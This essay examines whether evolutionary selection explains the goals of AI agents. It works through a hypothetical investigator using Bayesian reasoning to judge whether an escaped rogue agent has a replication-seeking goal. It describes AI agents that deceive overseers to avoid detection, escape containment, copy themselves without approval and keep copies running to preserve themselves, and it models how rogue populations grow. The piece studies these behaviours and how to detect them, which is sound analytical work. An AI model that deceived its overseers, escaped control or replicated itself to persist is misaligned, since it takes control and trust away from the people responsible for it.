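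The two sides also disagree about how to act while the danger is uncertain. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want to base policy on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that holding back a technology can also lead to deaths, as when several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots that the disease itself caused more often. He still supports their proposal to ban releasing self-replicating agents.

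In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators. They want a test for when an AI system, together with the software around it, becomes able to evolve. Such a test could settle part of the disagreement between Boudry and his critics. It might measure how many copies an agent makes without a person's approval, how closely the copies resemble it, and whether their differences affect how many further copies they leave.

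### Does an AI want anything?

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that the debate confuses two kinds of goal. Evolved creatures have drives that persist in every situation and belong to a self they try to preserve, while AI systems have narrow, context-dependent targets, with no self and no wish to continue. He says that a language model nobody is using will just sit there.

This combines several things that can exist separately. An agent that kept working towards the same result for days, in situations its designers never planned for, would have a goal even if it had no sense of self. If that result was having more copies of itself, the agent would still be a problem for the people whose servers it used. Boudry's point is a better reply to the assumption that any highly capable AI must have a drive to survive.

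Boudry applies the same reasoning to deception. A moth with false eyes on its wings does not know that it is deceiving birds, but the genes for those false eyes spread because moths that fool birds leave more offspring. He says this does not apply to a language model once people are using it, because its future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

That is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he writes that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it. If companies replace the models they catch deceiving people, a model's future does depend on whether it gets caught. Undetected deception would then have an advantage over deception that is detected, much as in Harris's model, where judges reward deception by mistake.

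Boudry and Friederich have a stronger argument about where the deception would come from. If an AI hides its selfishness because it knows that people would otherwise reject it, it must already be selfish, so people's rejection of selfish AIs can't explain how it became selfish. Selection could have produced the selfishness, they say, only if AIs had gradually become more selfish over many generations without their designers noticing and responding.

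The objection counts against the claim that selection would create selfish motives from nothing, but not against the claim that selection would spread them. Training might produce a few agents with a selfish goal they can hide, and testing might then remove those that hide it badly. Müller and colleagues need only the second, weaker claim, since they say that deception is dangerous whether it evolved or came from training.

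### From most agents to this one

Each of these warnings and replies can be read as a claim about what share of agents will have some trait, or as a claim about a particular agent. The table states each conclusion both ways. The authors argue mainly for the claims about shares. A reader might infer the claims about a particular agent from them, and the last column gives what the reader would have to add to justify that inference.

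| | As a claim about shares | As a claim about one agent | What the step requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Most of the influential agents will behave selfishly. | This influential agent has selfish goals. | Nearly all influential agents behave this way, and they do so because of selfish goals. |
| Boudry and Friederich | Selfish agents needn't become common while people control which AIs get copied. | This agent isn't selfish. | People have removed nearly all selfish agents, including those that hide it, and this agent comes from the population they control. |
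| Müller and colleagues | Deceptive agents will become common where AIs copy themselves without human control. | This escaped agent has a goal of deceiving people. | Its ancestors evolved in such an environment, nearly all agents there deceive, and copies inherit a goal of deceiving. |
| Ramsey and Tao | Dangerous traits can become common without selfishness. | This agent is dangerous although it isn't selfish. | This agent has one of those traits and is in a position to do harm with it. |

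Hendrycks's claim about shares concerns only the most influential agents. Suppose ten of a thousand agents run power grids and banks, and nine of those ten are selfish while the other 991 agents are not. Most of the influential agents would be selfish, as he predicts, but an agent chosen at random would almost certainly be unselfish.

It is easy to overlook the agent's ancestry in the claim about Müller and colleagues' escaped agent. An agent that left a company's network yesterday did not evolve in the wild. If it deceives people, the reason is probably its training or its instructions. After many generations of copying outside anyone's control, its descendants might be deceptive because of selection, but that would not explain deception in the first agent to escape.

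Inheriting a goal is also different from inheriting a behaviour. A copy might keep deceiving people because it has the same script for answering security questions, even if the original got its goal of avoiding detection from notes that nobody copied.

Even all these additions give a reader only good reason to believe that the agent has the trait. To claim that selection explains why this same agent has its goal rather than lacks it, the reader would also have to answer Sober's argument.

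### Disagreements about strength and about explanation

Much of the published debate is about how strong selection on AI is and who controls it. The open questions include whether customers reward safety, whether releasing open models takes control of reproduction away from humans, and how soon agents might evolve in the wild. Better evidence could answer these questions, and the answers would change how common we should expect each goal to be among AI agents.

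Boudry and his critics also disagree about what selection explains. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar, or cannabis for a stronger effect. Boudry thinks it adds nothing to say that the plants manipulated their breeders, because the breeders' own preferences already explain the result. More facts about how fast the plants spread wouldn't settle this disagreement. Such facts also wouldn't settle whether a trait with selfish effects shows a selfish motive.

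Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI that planned its own successors would make evolution less Darwinian, because foresight would do some of what selection does in nature. Steels and his colleagues find the same ability alarming. In an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they point out that AI could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. These views are compatible, because selection might explain less about such an AI's goals even as those goals changed faster.

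None of the warnings depends on Neander being right that selection explains the traits of individuals. When resistant bacteria become common in a hospital, its patients are in more danger, whether or not anyone can explain why a particular bacterium has the resistance gene. If most of the agents on a network were trying to spread, the people who ran it would face a similar danger, even if selection explained only how common such agents were.

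People could limit the spread of replication-seeking goals without settling whether selection explains an agent's goals. *Evolvable AI* recommends that people keep complete control over the reproduction of AI systems. Suppose the people running a network of agents enforced a rule that no agent could leave more than one copy, counting itself. Agents with a replication-seeking goal could no longer increase their share by copying themselves more than the others did. The rule would work whatever had given them the goal, but it wouldn't remove the goal from agents that already had it.

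## One escaped agent: what population shares tell an investigator

The published warnings are about whole populations, but someone who finds a rogue agent has to deal with that particular one. Suppose an investigator finds an agent on a server. She wants to know whether it has a replication-seeking goal, because an agent with that goal will probably look for another way to spread if she blocks the one it is using. Even if it has copied itself, that doesn't settle the question, since agents can make copies for other reasons.

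The case is hypothetical and its numbers are invented. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes a full escape from breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment. By October 2026, AI agents had already broken into systems and out of containment, but a full escape was still hypothetical.

### If the Oslo agent is the original escapee

The agent may have escaped from a company's network last night and not yet copied itself. In that case there has been no selection among rogue agents, because there is only one. Any replication-seeking goal it has must come from its training, its instructions (including any notes it wrote for itself) or someone operating it.

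The investigator can test these possibilities on an isolated network. Suppose the agent tries to preserve copies of itself in 90% of test runs, but in only 5% when she gives the same weights ordinary instructions. The original instructions clearly matter, so she gives them to a different model. If that model tries to preserve copies in 85% of runs, the instructions are enough to produce the behaviour in more than one model. If it does so in only 10%, the behaviour depends on the combination of the instructions and the first model's training. To check for an operator, she can cut off outside messages. If the agent then stops trying to copy itself, it was probably following an operator's orders.

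Real investigators have had less evidence. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) relied only on public data about reported rogue activity by OpenAI agents. The agents had searched for statistics on prescriptions, trade and universities, which suggested that someone had originally given them a research task, possibly as part of an evaluation. This inference is reasonable, though the public record was incomplete.

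Population shares can still help an investigator judge whether an original escapee has a particular goal, but the relevant population is the company's own agents. If one in 1,000 of them has a replication-seeking goal, and an agent with the goal is 50 times as likely to escape as one without it, the chance that an escapee has the goal is 50 in 1,049, or 4.8%. The escape is therefore evidence that the agent has the goal, but like Sam's admission to the reading room, it doesn't explain why the agent has it.

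### If it is a descendant

Now suppose the escape happened long ago. The original agent had no replication-seeking goal, but a setup script kept installing copies of the agent on new machines until there were 1,000 agents. Changes to their notes then gave ten of them the goal. From then on, the number of agents with the goal grows by a factor of 1.2 in each round of copying, while the number without it stays the same. A new copy has the goal if and only if the agent it was copied from has it.

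After *t* rounds there are 10 × 1.2*ᵗ* agents with the goal and 990 without it. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a randomly chosen agent has the goal:

odds after *t* rounds = (10 ÷ 990) × 1.2*ᵗ*

More generally, if the two kinds multiply by *a* and *b* in each round,

odds after *t* rounds = starting odds × (*a* ÷ *b*)*ᵗ*

The share is the odds divided by one plus the odds. Over 20 rounds, the odds grow by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38.3, to 0.387, so the share is 0.387 ÷ 1.387, or 27.9%. Biology LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* derives the same formula for two versions of a gene in organisms that each carry one copy.

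The table shows how much the answer depends on the growth advantage, *a* ÷ *b*. The share starts at 1% in every row.

| Growth advantage | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.6% | 6.4% | 31.4% |
| 1.2 | 5.9% | 27.9% | 93.7% |
| 1.3 | 12.2% | 65.7% | 99.7% |

If an investigator knows that 20 rounds have passed, but only that the advantage is between 1.1 and 1.3, she can't tell whether the goal is rare or most agents have it. She also has to assume that the advantage stayed constant. If the goal only began to help after round 15, when defenders blocked the setup script, it would have grown for only five of the 20 rounds.

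The formula also leaves out chance, which matters while few agents have the goal. If the number of successors each of these agents leaves follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.2, a line that starts with one agent has a 69% chance of eventually dying out. With ten agents at the start, the chance that all their lines die out is about 2%.

### When copies lose the goal

Exact inheritance matters about as much as the growth advantage. Suppose that in each round, one in twenty of the agents that should inherit the goal doesn't, perhaps because the notes didn't transfer. The number of agents with the goal then grows by a factor of 1.2 × 0.95, or 1.14, per round, and the agents that lose it join the rest. After 20 rounds, the goal's share is 11.6% instead of 27.9%. It also never rises above 70%, because agents with the goal keep producing agents without it. If one in five loses the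 goal, the factor is 0.96, and the goal becomes rarer even though the agents that have it make the most copies.

Mistakes that add the goal have a larger effect here than mistakes that remove it. If the goal is always inherited, but 1% of the agents without it pick it up in each round, 72.7% of agents have it after 20 rounds. More than four fifths of the agents with the goal would have got it from one of these later changes, so an investigator who assumed that the Oslo agent's goal came from the original ten agents would probably be wrong.

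She may not know whether the agent is the original escapee or a descendant from round 20. If she thinks the chances are 30% and 70%, her combined estimate is 0.3 × 4.8% + 0.7 × 27.9%, or about 21%. From here on, we suppose that copying logs show it is a descendant from round 20, and that the simple assumptions behind the 27.9% figure hold.

### Whether the population grows

The investigator can't work out from a share how many agents there are. If the number of agents with the goal were multiplied by 0.96 each round and the number of others by 0.8, the advantage would still be 1.2 and the share after 20 rounds would still be 27.9%, but the population would have fallen from 1,000 to about 16.

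Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, offer a model of when a population of rogue agents grows. In each period, all *N* agents work together on one attempt to gain more computing power, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds an average of κ new agents for every existing one. Meanwhile a fraction μ of the existing agents disappears, for instance because someone shuts them down. The expected growth per agent in each period is

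κ × *p*(*N*) − μ

The population therefore grows if *p*(*N*) is greater than μ ÷ κ, and shrinks if it is smaller. If the agents worked separately, their chance of success would not depend on the population's size, so the population would grow only if each agent was capable enough by itself. But if larger groups succeed more often, there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, even though no agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this the strong Allee effect.

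In one illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time and needs 20% to break even. Doubling the number of agents reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, so the group needs about 463 agents to break even. A laboratory that tested only 16 would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that a large one would shrink too. In another version, agents in very large groups get in each other's way, and the population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 agents.

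Crawley and Tanaka don't establish whether any real population is near such a threshold. The public results they found on cybersecurity tasks covered groups of at most 16 agents. Their model also keeps the mix of agents fixed as the population grows, so it can't predict the share of agents with a replication-seeking goal. But it can help the investigator judge whether the Oslo agent is likely to have many relatives elsewhere.

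The model counts both copies and agents that the group recruits. A recruited agent didn't inherit its goal from the group, so the odds formula doesn't apply to it.

### How the agent came to her attention

The 27.9% figure is for an agent picked at random, but investigators rarely find agents that way. Agents that keep trying to spread may set off more alarms. If they are twice as likely to be noticed as other agents, the odds double from 0.387 to 0.774, and the chance that the Oslo agent has the goal rises to 43.6%. If they hide well and are half as likely to be noticed, the chance falls to 16.2%.

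Most philosophers accept that people should reason from all their evidence, and Kotzen points out in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* that this often includes how they collected it. He discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of fish caught in a net. If the holes are too big to hold small fish, a catch of only large fish is little evidence of whether the lake has small ones.

Roche and Sober (2019), in *Discrimination-Conduciveness and Observation Selection Effects*, describe these effects as changes in how well observations can discriminate between hypotheses. In the Oslo case, suppose the investigator sees in the logs that the agent copied itself yesterday. If she found the agent by checking servers at random, the log entry is some evidence that it has the goal. But if she found it through an alarm that goes off only when an agent copies itself, every agent she finds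 will have done so. She then learns nothing from the log entry that she didn't already know from the alarm, and counting both would count the same evidence twice.

### An agent that passes up a chance

The investigator next moves the agent to an isolated network and leaves an unprotected machine within its reach. The agent has time and spare computing power, but it doesn't copy itself. Suppose 10% of agents with a replication-seeking goal wouldn't copy themselves in this situation, compared with 60% of agents without that goal. This result is six times as likely if the agent lacks the goal, so she divides the odds by six. They fall from 0.774 to 0.129, and the chance that the agent has the goal falls from 43.6% to 11.4%.

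If the agent had copied itself, the chance that it had the goal would have risen less, to 63.5%. Given the opportunity, 90% of agents with the goal would copy themselves, but so would 40% of the others, so the odds would rise by a factor of only 2.25.

These calculations are only right if the percentages fit agents like the one she has found. If the alarm mostly catches agents that copy themselves a lot, those it catches without the goal might pass up the opportunity only 20% of the time, instead of 60%. The agent's restraint would then only halve the odds that it has the goal, and the probability would be back at 27.9%. An agent with the goal might also suspect a trap and wait. If agents with the goal passed up the opportunity as often as agents without it, she would learn nothing from the test. She would do better to vary the opportunities and look for a pattern, which is also closer to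 what having a goal means.

### Which agents should she compare it with?

So far the investigator has treated the Oslo agent as one of all the rogue agents in round 20. She could also compare it with a narrower group. Say her colleagues have worked out the goals of 400 rogue agents:

- Of all 400, 112 have a replication-seeking goal (28%).
- Of the 50 that run on the same weights as the Oslo agent, 30 have it (60%).
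- Of the 40 that they found on university servers, like the one in Oslo, 4 have it (10%).
- Only two agents belong to both of these smaller groups, and one of them has it (50%).

The Oslo agent belongs to all four groups, so any of the four percentages could be used as the chance that it has the goal. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The narrowest group uses the most information about the agent, but it has only two cases, which is far too few to rely on.

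Knowing what affects agents' goals and survival can help her choose what to take into account. The weights may hold the goal or make it easier to acquire, so she has an obvious reason to consider them. A university server probably doesn't give agents goals or take them away, but it may still be informative if universities delete agents that spread quickly and overlook quiet ones. In that case, she should consider the weights and the server together, and may need a statistical model that uses the other 398 agents to estimate what she can't learn from the two she has.

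*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single individual. A company that screened 10,000 agents could check whether about 60% of the agents it had given a 60% chance of having the goal turned out to have it. That check wouldn't show that 60% was the right figure for the agent in Oslo.

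She also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. If she compares the Oslo agent only with agents that passed up a chance to copy themselves, she has already taken its restraint into account and shouldn't also divide the odds by six.

### When the share stops mattering

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed dividing a population into groups until no further fact would change the probability of the outcome within any group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives one of his examples, in which some people with a streptococcal infection take penicillin. Penicillin improves the chance of a quick recovery unless the bacteria are resistant. So once a doctor knows that a patient has the resistant strain, learning whether she took penicillin doesn't change the estimate of her chance of a quick recovery.

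Something similar happens when one fact makes another irrelevant to a prediction, which philosophers call screening off. If the investigator knows well enough what an agent's make-up (its weights, instructions, memory and software) disposes it to do, the share of other agents with the goal adds nothing:

P(goal, given the make-up and the share) = P(goal, given the make-up)

"Well enough" is a demanding condition. Even with a copy of every file, she might not know how the agent would behave, because nobody can simply read a goal off billions of weights. She has to rely on tests, and as long as they are imperfect, the share of agents with the goal still matters. Suppose a test gives the right answer for 95% of agents with the goal and 95% of those without it, and the Oslo agent tests positive. If 1% of its population has the goal, the chance that the agent has it is only 16.1%. If 93.7% have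 it, the chance is 99.6%. With a test that is right 99.99% of the time, the two figures are 99.0% and almost 100%, so it hardly matters which population the agent came from.

An earlier cause is still a cause even when knowing about it no longer improves a prediction. A doctor who knows exactly how much penicillin is in a patient's blood learns nothing more about her chances from hearing that she took her pills, even though the pills put the penicillin there. Similarly, once an investigator knows an agent's make-up, facts about the population add nothing to a prediction about the agent, but selection in that population may still be a cause of the make-up, so screening off doesn't support Sober.

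We can't tell from probabilities alone which facts are causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the same pattern of probabilities can arise whether A causes B and B causes C, or B causes both A and C. Neander can therefore accept that an agent's make-up screens off the population's history and still argue that past selection helped produce that make-up, so Sober needs his argument about identity to answer her.

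### Three separate results

Suppose the investigator runs many more tests, and they show that the Oslo agent does have a replication-seeking goal. This better evidence replaces her prediction of 11.4%, but the prediction was not necessarily a mistake, because about one in nine agents that matched her earlier evidence would have the goal.

She still doesn't know how the agent got the goal. In its notes she finds the sentence "Always keep other copies running", and when she removes it from a test copy, that copy no longer tries to preserve itself. Earlier versions of the notes show that the agent's parent had the same sentence, as did every ancestor back to one of the original ten. That original agent wrote it after a crash destroyed a week of its work. The crash, the sentence and the copying together explain how the goal reached Oslo.

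The low estimate doesn't weaken the investigator's account. On Salmon's model, someone can explain an unlikely outcome just as well as a likely one, provided they have identified the relevant factors and their probabilities. Others think statistics explain only why an outcome had a certain probability, not why it happened. The investigator's account doesn't depend on who is right, because she has traced the sentence through the agent's own history.

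Finally, she may want to know why the number of agents with the goal rose from ten to about 383. It rose because it was multiplied by 1.2 in each round. If it had been multiplied by 1.1, there would be about 67 agents with the goal. The Oslo agent might still be one of those 67, with the same sentence in its notes and the same crash in its past.

On the other hand, if a person had typed the sentence into that earlier agent's notes, the Oslo agent's goal would have a different origin, but there could still be 383 agents with the goal. If the investigator had found the Oslo agent by checking servers at random, her first estimate would have been 27.9% instead of 43.6%, even though the histories of the agent and the population would have been the same.
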